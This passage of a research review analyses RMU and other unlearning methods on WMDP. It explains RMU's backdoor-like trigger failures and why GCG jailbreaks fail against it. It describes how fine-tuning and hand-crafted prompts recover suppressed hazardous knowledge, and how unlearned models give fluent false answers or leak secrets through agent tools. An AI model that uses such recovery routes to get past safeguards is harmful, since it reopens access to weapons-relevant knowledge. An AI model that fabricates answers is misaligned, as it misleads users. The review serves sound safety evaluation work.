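Dang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the later layers of an RMU model receive nearly the same input for every hazardous question, which would explain such a malfunction. To check this, they gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, let it write 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest logit at every token. In the original model, these values were spread widely. After RMU, they were lower and clustered around a single peak. Dang and colleagues interpreted the lower values as a loss of confidence, which is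 a little imprecise because all the logits can shift together without changing any probability. A model that had only lost the facts would probably be less confident too. The narrow spread is more informative, since we would expect it from a model that processes different questions in nearly the same way.

The effects of scale and layer are harder to explain by deletion. With the target length $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and failed at layers 11 to 31, where the activations were already longer than $c$. Raising $c$ made WMDP accuracy fall faster and further and turned the activations more nearly parallel to the random vector, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy considerably.

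RMU's failure in layers 11 to 31 had much to do with the length of its vector. Adaptive RMU, which scales the vector to the activations, lowered biology accuracy in those layers by an average of 15.6 points more than RMU did. This is evidence against the idea that RMU works only in early layers because the model stores its facts there. If RMU mainly worked by deleting facts, their location should have mattered more.

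Dang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why GCG, the automated jailbreak search, failed against an RMU model. GCG chooses its changes to the prompt by estimating how much each would help. In an RMU model, the activation on hazardous text stays close to $c \cdot u$ whatever the prompt contains. Writing $\mathcal{J}$ for the attacker's loss, $g$ for the later layers and $\varepsilon$ for the small remaining variation, the quantity that guides the search is

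$$\nabla_{x}\, \mathcal{J}\big(g(c \cdot u + \varepsilon)\big) \approx 0$$

No change to the prompt $x$ seems to help, so GCG has no signal to guide its search. Dang and colleagues count this as robustness. It does protect against GCG, but GCG would fail in the same way if the later layers still held every fact they had before unlearning. Dang and colleagues also ran no new attacks to test their argument and relied on the WMDP team's two prompts. If $\varepsilon$ carries remnants of the original activation, an attacker would have a weak signal instead of none.

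### An accidental backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with an output the attacker chose. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* argues that unlearning does the same thing by accident. The forget corpus acts as the poisoned data, its words as the triggers, and RMU's random vector as the chosen output. The retain loss acts as a defence because it trains the model to behave normally on everything else.

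The paper models a trigger word in a harmless question as a small random disturbance to the activations, with mean zero and variance $\eta$. The resulting change in the model's output, $\Delta$, then follows a normal distribution:

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \eta\, J^\top J\right)$$

$J$ describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. A word therefore does more harm if it changes the activations more or if the later layers are more sensitive to those changes.

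The assumption of a small disturbance with no preferred direction fits RMU poorly, because RMU trains the model to add a long vector in one particular direction. The disturbances looked roughly normal and centred near zero when plotted along their two main directions of variation, but this doesn't settle the question, because the usual procedure for such a plot subtracts the average first, which would hide a shift common to all of them. The backdoor comparison rests on the observation that a single harmless word can make the model fail, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

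The same paper extends the argument to methods such as NPO, which work on a model's predictions instead of its activations. Adding small random noise of variance $\mu$ to the activations on a text raises the expected loss on that text by about

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the original activations. NPO raises the same loss directly, so the paper treats the two families as versions of one process. This seems too quick. Two methods can raise the same loss in different ways, and models unlearned with NPO and RMU fail quite differently when they have to write an answer.

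The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a little independent noise to the activations of ordinary text during training. The model has to behave normally despite the noise, so it should become less sensitive to a stray trigger word. According to the paper, this makes unlearned models significantly more robust while preserving their forgetting and general performance. That would help people whose harmless questions happen to contain a hazardous word. It wouldn't show that the model had lost any more knowledge, because the training only makes it better at behaving normally on such questions.

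The paper also concludes that these methods "hide rather than erase target knowledge". Its evidence more strongly supports the claim that they hide knowledge than the claim that they do not erase it. A trigger that disrupts processing is enough to hide knowledge, but the underlying knowledge could be intact, damaged or gone.

### What the models answer

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested whether unlearned models admit they don't know something. They gave each model about 1,200 WMDP-Bio questions in open-ended form and counted the replies in which the model refused or said it did not know. After each of those replies, they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know the answer.

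| Model | Refuses or admits ignorance | Also does so when asked again |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

The RMU model almost never admitted ignorance. Only 1.4% of its replies, about 16, were counted as doing so, and some of those may be counting errors. The program that counted refusals searched for typical phrases, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that GPT-4.1-mini classified as non-refusals.

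The RMU model sometimes gave fluent but false answers instead. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks, it made up a description. The NPO model answered the same question with repeated, abnormal tokens. RMU models can also produce gibberish, as Yi-34B did in the jailbreak test. The strength of the disruption may determine whether a user sees a fluent falsehood or gibberish.

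A fluent made-up answer doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or is malfunctioning, because TOFU's retrained model also makes things up about authors it was not trained on. Another test by Gu and colleagues distinguishes these better. They added a fifth option, "I don't know", at a random position in each multiple-choice question. In a second run, they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California". A model that picks at random would choose the added option 20% of the time in either run.

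The original model chose "I don't know" on 9.9% of the questions and the irrelevant sentence on 3.7%. The RMU model chose them on 18.3% and 15.5%, respectively. Someone who has forgotten all their virology can still see that a remark about the weather doesn't answer a question about viruses. The RMU model mostly can't, which is good evidence that it is failing to process the options, not just to recall a fact. It still chose the irrelevant sentence a few points less often than random guessing would, so it probably processes a little of the content.

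Gu and colleagues designed this test mainly to expose methods like NPO. When "I don't know" was always the last option, those models chose it very often because they were avoiding the letters A to D. They chose the irrelevant sentence just as often, and NPO's rates fell to 19.2% and 17.7% once the position varied.

A model trained directly to say "I don't know" keeps nearly all its ability to answer, as Fan and colleagues' multiple-choice results also suggested. In one experiment, such a model scored 70.7% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 71.1% before the training.

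ReVa, Gu and colleagues' proposed remedy, starts from an RMU model and changes the target of the forget loss. They asked the model 20 unanswerable questions, told it to admit uncertainty, and averaged its activations just before it replied. They then trained the model to produce that average on hazardous text, instead of a random vector. The resulting model declined about 61% of the questions and kept its general knowledge. Over five rounds of follow-up questions, the share it declined fell from 64% to 25%. Without RMU first, the same training had almost no effect, and the model declined only 2.4% of the questions.

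For a user, a refusal is clearly better than an invented answer. But ReVa links the admission of ignorance to the subject, much as RMU links the random vector to it, so the model can decline without any check of what its weights contain. If the facts are still there, "I don't know" is a false description of the model. Gu and colleagues accept the refusals as genuine partly because the model's WMDP score is near chance, but a malfunction would give the same score.

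### Signs that an outsider could see

These failures also mean that a model's outputs can reveal that it was made to unlearn a subject. An NPO model is easy to detect from its text, since it answered only 53 questions correctly on a general-knowledge test where the original model answered 1,591. An RMU model is much harder to detect on ordinary subjects, since it answered 1,597 correctly on the same test and followed instructions about as well as the original.

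RMU leaves traces that appear when the unlearned subject comes up. Gu and colleagues varied the layout of their multiple-choice questions, for example by changing line breaks or using lower-case letters. The rate of choosing "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across layouts for the original model and 12.1 for the RMU model. Someone who can see the logits could look for the narrow, lowered distribution that Dang and colleagues found. A user with only a chat window could ask the same harmless questions with and without a suspected trigger word and compare the answers.

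An auditor could use such signs to check whether a developer had applied unlearning. An attacker could also use them to learn which subjects the developer thought worth hiding. Their reliability is uncertain, because these experiments were designed to explain failures and did not measure how often a detector would be wrong. A model damaged by careless fine-tuning might show similar signs.

### Is a malfunction good enough?

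An attacker gains nothing from gibberish, at least while the weights stay private, and a developer might care only that the model doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But other people whose questions use the same words can get gibberish too.

Biologists and security staff use the trigger words most. RMU damages performance on virology and computer security, and the swapped answers suggest that it also hurts performance on questions about other subjects whenever they mention a trigger. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the cybersecurity retain corpus, made of ordinary computing text, shared 27.5% of its single words and 12.3% of its two-word sequences with the text to be forgotten. For biology, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. Not every shared word is a trigger, since many are presumably common words, but a method that reacts to vocabulary will have trouble sparing people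 who write about these subjects professionally.

Training on retained text from these users' own fields doesn't yet solve the problem. Chen and colleagues used such text in their harder test, where RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score only from 44.8% to 41.1%, yet its MMLU score still fell from 58.5% to 51.9%. Their own method lowered the cybersecurity score only to 37.1%. So far, it has been hard to disrupt a model enough to block misuse without also hindering legitimate work.

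The way RMU fails adds to the harm. A security analyst who gets gibberish will notice and look elsewhere, but a doctor who gets a confident, invented account of a withdrawn drug may not. RMU might also allow a new kind of misuse, in which someone makes a model misread a document just by putting a trigger word in it.

The WMDP team's proposal to keep an unmodified model for vetted professionals would help some of these users, but not a student with a homework question on viruses or the person asking about restaurants. A filter in front of a closed model could refuse hazardous questions and leave other answers unchanged, and the simple filters that researchers tried in 2024 damaged virology performance far less than RMU did. Disrupting the model is worth the extra damage only if it is harder to get around than a filter, which depends on what knowledge remains in the weights and how easily someone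 can recover it.

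## Can the removed knowledge be recovered?

Someone who can train an RMU model further can recover much of the removed knowledge. Two research teams found that a small amount of extra training restored most of the accuracy lost to RMU, even on facts absent from the extra training data. RMU therefore suppresses much of the knowledge without removing it. In the widest comparison of methods, attacks that changed only the prompt recovered much less than further training did.

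### What "removed" could mean

A low WMDP score directly supports only the weakest of three claims about an unlearned model.

| Claim | What a tester needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails this question format | Prompts in that format | A score clearly above chance |
| The model fails under any prompt | Prompts of every kind | One way of asking that gets correct answers |
| The weights no longer hold the facts | The weights | Facts that return although nobody retaught them |

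A model can fail every four-option question and still give the answer when someone words the request differently. The facts can also remain in its weights even when no known prompt elicits them.

No experiment can prove that every prompt will fail to recover the removed knowledge, because nobody can try them all. The WMDP team tried an automated jailbreak search on two prompts without success. But *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites a later study, led by WMDP first author Nathaniel Li, in which people got past RMU with hand-crafted prompts. RMU had held up well against many automated attacks, which made it look more resistant to jailbreaks than it was.

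This also weakens the WMDP paper's argument from linear probes, which found almost none of the hazardous knowledge in the activations of RMU models. If the right prompts can still extract that knowledge, the probes must have missed it.

Fine-tuning can test whether knowledge remains in a model's weights, but it can also teach the model that knowledge again, which was the problem with the WMDP team's own fine-tuning check. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by measuring how quickly the knowledge returns, but there is no agreed speed that shows it was still there. A method that only makes a model slower to train would also appear to have removed knowledge.

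### Teaching some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights of a model trained on it. If unlearning has fully removed the date, the weights should no longer differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Writing $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

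$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. A model that has lost the date can still rule out a founding a million years ago.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and apply unlearning to all of them. They then randomly split the facts into two groups, retrain the model on one group, and test it on the other.

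Suppose a school has 200 lockers and paints each one red, blue, green or yellow at random. A model learns every locker's colour, and after unlearning it scores 25% when asked for them. An examiner then reteaches it the colours of 100 lockers and asks about the other 100.

Knowing that locker 12 is red doesn't help with locker 57. A model that had really lost the colours would get about 25 of the 100 held-out lockers right, give or take about four. If it gets 80 right, luck can't explain the score, which is more than twelve standard errors above chance. The retraining contained no information about these lockers, so the colours must have been in the weights all along. If the examiner had retaught all 200 colours and then tested the model on the same 200, a score of 80% would have shown only that the model can learn.

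Retraining a model on some of the locker colours can bring back the others because unlearning may have hidden them all in the same way. If the model learned to fail on locker colours in general, training it to answer some of the questions can undo that failure for the rest. This seems likely with RMU, which trains a model to produce the same vector for every text on a subject.

If retraining a model on some of the removed facts also brings back others, those facts were still in the model. If the others stay lost, unlearning may have erased them, or it may have suppressed each fact separately, so that restoring some does not restore the rest.

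### Years, birthdays and WMDP

Deeb and Roger ran the exam on four sets of facts. In each run they retaught 628 and tested 157.

| Dataset | What the model should forget | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The dates of major events in the 20th century | Original training |
| MMLU | Facts from groups of subjects with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Original training |
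| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented people | Fine-tuning |

They had to shorten WMDP because many of its questions overlap. Some cybersecurity questions follow the same template, and others ask about the same fact in slightly different words, so reteaching one could reveal the answer to another. Their filter was deliberately aggressive and discarded about three-quarters of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, though they thought most of the discarded questions were probably fine.

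They tested RMU, gradient difference and random incorrect answer, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference makes the forget text less probable and the retain text more probable. Random incorrect answer trains the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options. All three methods used plain sentences, while the retraining and the exam used multiple-choice questions. The main results come from models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain material, since a method that wrecks the whole model is useless.

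The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the untaught facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts}}$$

Both models go through the same retraining first. For knowledge from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and dataset. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy lost in the unlearned Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team published.

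The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge is recovered, because a model that guesses still gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, and that score's margin above chance would be 81% of the original model's. The conclusion still holds after this correction and after allowing for sampling error, which Deeb and Roger put at no more than about 5.5 points on any score.

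A more serious worry is that retraining on test questions might improve a model's test-taking, especially on WMDP, where correct answers tend to be longer. The Years questions largely avoid this problem because all four options are years, often only a few years apart, and their wording gives no hint of the answer.

Deeb and Roger also checked that reteaching some birthdays doesn't reveal others. They taught some of the birthdays to a model that had never seen any of them, and its best score on the rest was 31.2%. As in the main experiment, they picked the best result from several training settings, so a score a few points above 25% is expected. The other datasets don't allow this check because an ordinary model already knows much of their content.

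RMU removed little more knowledge even when researchers stopped limiting its strength to protect the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger applied it to the Years facts so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, but after retraining, accuracy was still high on dates that the retraining had not included.

### The exception

For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or random incorrect answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give about 25%, so these two methods may really have removed most of them. After RMU, the recovery rate was high even for the birthdays.

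Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are less deeply embedded in a model and easier to undo than facts from original training. They have only one dataset of this kind, and they nearly drew the wrong conclusion from it because some of the invented people in an earlier version shared a name. With that version, retraining recovered the information after all three unlearning methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

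If they are right, unlearning looks more durable on benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts than it would be on hazardous knowledge. TOFU is one of these benchmarks, so the relearning tests that Yang and colleagues ran on it may be too favourable to unlearning.

The exam can also miss knowledge that is still there. Deeb and Roger tested this with a model in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught it random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. They also made it retain other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't just fail on all birthdays. After unlearning, the model scored 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and 82% on the others. Retraining brought the first score back up to 83%.

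So the exam can find facts that a model hides person by person, though this case was artificial. It would probably fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network. It also can't test the removal of a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into unrelated parts.

### Sixteen steps of further training

Łucki and colleagues also found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that unlearned models are vulnerable to attacks that would fail if the information were gone.

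The widest comparison of methods comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They borrowed the safety engineering principle that a structure should withstand more than the loads it will meet in use, and tested language models with changes to their weights or activations as well as with difficult prompts. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the WMDP biology corpus, and saved each model at eight stages of training. They then added one published model and tested all 65 with six kinds of tampering and five kinds of prompt attack, four automated and one using prompts written by people.

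The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version of each method, the highest score any attack produced, and the model's MT-Bench score for conversation.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
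| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

All the fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer and used at most 128 examples. The RMU model's score rose by 31 points, about 70% of what it had lost. Only TAR kept more of its effect, and the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

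A set of 128 passages seems too small to teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions. But part of the gain may have nothing to do with facts. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues score about 40% on WMDP-Bio, largely through shortcuts, so roughly the first 14 points of the RMU model's recovery, from 26% to 40%, could simply mean that it was working normally again. The other 17 points, from 40% to 57%, are harder to explain without stored knowledge. This division is rough because the two studies used different base models, but it suggests that the full rise overstates how many facts came back.

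The prompt attacks were much less effective. The best one raised RMU's score by eight points, and the scores of several methods barely changed. Che and colleagues optimised each attack to work across many questions, which kept it from simply forcing the model to pick the right letter on a single question.

They also asked whether tampering could predict how well a model would resist prompts that nobody has tried yet. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed private attacks that most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models. A developer who keeps the weights private can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might recover. The private attacks recovered more than fine-tuning on the other five models, so the estimate isn't a strict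 upper limit. All 65 models also came from a single base model.

### Models that never learned the material

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, an unlearned model should respond to further training very differently from a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with versions of the unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training.

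Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run RMU. They chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had found it the strongest method overall. Stephen Casper had a leading role in both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

They then trained the models on the WMDP biology forget corpus for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This is a harsh test because experts wrote many of the benchmark's questions from papers in the corpus. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking, though the filtered models slowly learned some of the material, as any working model should.

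The most informative result comes from training the models on Wikitext, whose general articles contain very little about enhancing pathogens. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The models with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge, since Wikitext could hardly have supplied it.

This comparison also helps show whether retraining recovers old knowledge or teaches new knowledge, which Deeb and Roger could test only for birthdays. A model that lacks the biology does not learn it from a little training, even when the training text contains many of the answers. The 16-step recoveries therefore can't come mostly from the model learning new material. Llama 3 is a stronger model and may learn faster, but O'Brien and colleagues trained on more than a thousand times as many passages.

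One bad result for the filtered models came when the testers disturbed their activations directly. The models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, though their scores on fill-in questions did not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A recovered multiple-choice score is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it seems, even when testers can inspect the weights.

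They also caution against reading too much into the 10,000-step figure, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good hazardous text to be the real obstacle and cite the $200,000 cost of WMDP as a sign of how expensive such data can be. That figure includes the expert-written questions, so it is a poor guide to the price of the text alone.

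### Protection behind an interface

It is fair to judge RMU by the WMDP team's claims, which never included stopping people who retrain a model. If the weights stay on a company's servers, an outsider can't run either recovery experiment. Deeb and Roger themselves say that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since a developer might only need to make the knowledge hard enough to reach.

The prompt-attack results in Che and colleagues' comparison support this reply. An increase from 26% to 34% on a multiple-choice test gives an attacker little, and some of it may come from shortcuts. However, hand-crafted prompts have succeeded against RMU, which counts against the reply. So does Deeb and Roger's point that researchers keep overestimating how well models resist jailbreaks, which is why they still want removal. As long as the facts remain in the model, protection depends on nobody finding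 the right prompt, much as it did when developers relied on refusals.

An interface can also let outsiders fine-tune a model. Che and colleagues count fine-tuning services and stolen weights among the risks that their tampering tests address. For fine-tuning services, the WMDP team proposed applying unlearning after the customer's training. Neither recovery study tested that order, so whether it works is still an open question.

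Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, which can search for documents and call other programs. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tests unlearning in this setting. The information to be removed is personal details, such as birth dates and addresses, of 5,000 invented people. The benchmark contains no hazardous material and takes only the four-option format for one of its checks from WMDP. RMU is not among the 13 methods in the main comparison, so K-Bench provides little direct evidence about RMU, but it does show where an agent can leak information.

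Yu and colleagues put each secret in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, or a store of documents or records that the agent could search. They looked for it in everything the agent produced, including its written reasoning, the results of its tool calls and a summary they requested afterwards. When the secret was in the prompt or the store, an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B revealed it on 22% to 86% of queries. Tests for knowledge in the weights correctly detected nothing, because the secret had never been there. These leaks don't show that unlearning failed, since changing the weights could not have prevented them.

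Checking only the final answer can still miss leaks. In one case, a filter on the agent's reasoning reduced the share of final answers containing the secret from 83% to 46%, but the secret still appeared in tool call results, and the overall leak rate stayed at about 86%. When the secrets were in the weights, the same base model revealed 15% of them in its answers, and 68% once the testers also read the summaries.

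Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published methods that change a model's weights, and none demonstrably removed secrets stored there. Some left the secret easy to elicit, and others broke the agent. One trained the model to refuse, which stopped the leaks in these tests but didn't show that the knowledge was gone. The researchers had fine-tuned the secrets into the models, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove fine-tuned knowledge more easily. But the two studies set different standards, since K-Bench also requires the agent to keep working and to preserve other people's details. Yu and colleagues had to adapt the methods to their set-up, and they say that a poor result there doesn't refute a method's claims on its own benchmark.

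The clearest success was ECO, which detects forbidden questions and corrupts the input. It cut the leak rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 68% to 0.3% without affecting the secrets the model was meant to keep. But ECO doesn't change the weights, so by design it suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about a paper once they had its abstract. An agent that can search for hazardous biology raises the same problem. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering here because it stopped the models from using biology text even when the text contained the answer, so a malfunction on the subject is useful in this case. Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection. But the protection lasted only while the weights stayed private, since no model in the study withstood further training followed by questions with the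 source text supplied.

### Methods built to resist retraining

A 2024 paper by Tamirisa and colleagues, including Hendrycks and other members of the WMDP team, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to make unlearning last after a model's weights become public. During training, TAR simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusts the weights to make that attack fail.

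Only TAR mostly withstood the 16-step test, with its score rising from 28% to just 36%. But the TAR model scored 1.2 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original model, and its MMLU score fell from 64% to 54%. It was hard to retrain partly because its general abilities were so badly damaged. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own paper shows it failing against a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, citing two earlier evaluations that found it damaged models and was not very resistant to retraining.

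RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text, did no better. After a longer search over training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help either. The combination recovered to 64% under tampering, compared with 57% for RMU alone, though different training settings might account for the gap.

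Sharpness-aware training addresses a weakness in the usual objective, which asks only that the model's current weights do badly on the forget text. A small change to those weights might undo the effect. The method therefore looks for weights $\theta$ that still count as unlearned after the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has unlearned the text, and $\rho$ limits the size of the weight change. So the method gives no protection once retraining moves the weights further than $\rho$, and an attacker with the weights can keep training.

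A related approach, invariant risk minimisation, is meant to keep forgotten material from returning when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated task. Fan and colleagues included both approaches, combined with NPO, among their 12 methods. Members of the same group had developed both approaches, so the test was not independent.

Fan and colleagues found that no family of methods was best against every kind of retraining. Methods that act on predictions, such as NPO, generally held up better when someone retrained the model on part of the forgotten material, while RMU and its relatives held up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. RMU's advantage is useful to a developer whose customers fine-tune models for ordinary work, but a developer worried about attackers needs resistance to retraining on the forgotten material. That resistance was also more closely associated with resistance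 to jailbreaks.

Distillation comes closer to starting again, because the developer trains a second model to imitate the first without copying all its weights. In principle, knowledge that the first model never shows should not pass to the second. Fan and colleagues describe a version in which the second model starts from partly randomised weights. Lee and colleagues (2025) reported durable results, but their tests covered only models of up to 500 million parameters (a fourteenth the size of Zephyr-7B) and at most 500 steps of retraining, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

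None of these independent tests found a method that works on an already trained model of the usual size, keeps it fluent and withstands determined retraining. O'Brien and colleagues reported that the best earlier attempts withstood at most dozens or hundreds of fine-tuning examples. Their own models, trained on filtered data, withstood far more, but that protection requires training a model from scratch, an expense that unlearning was supposed to avoid.
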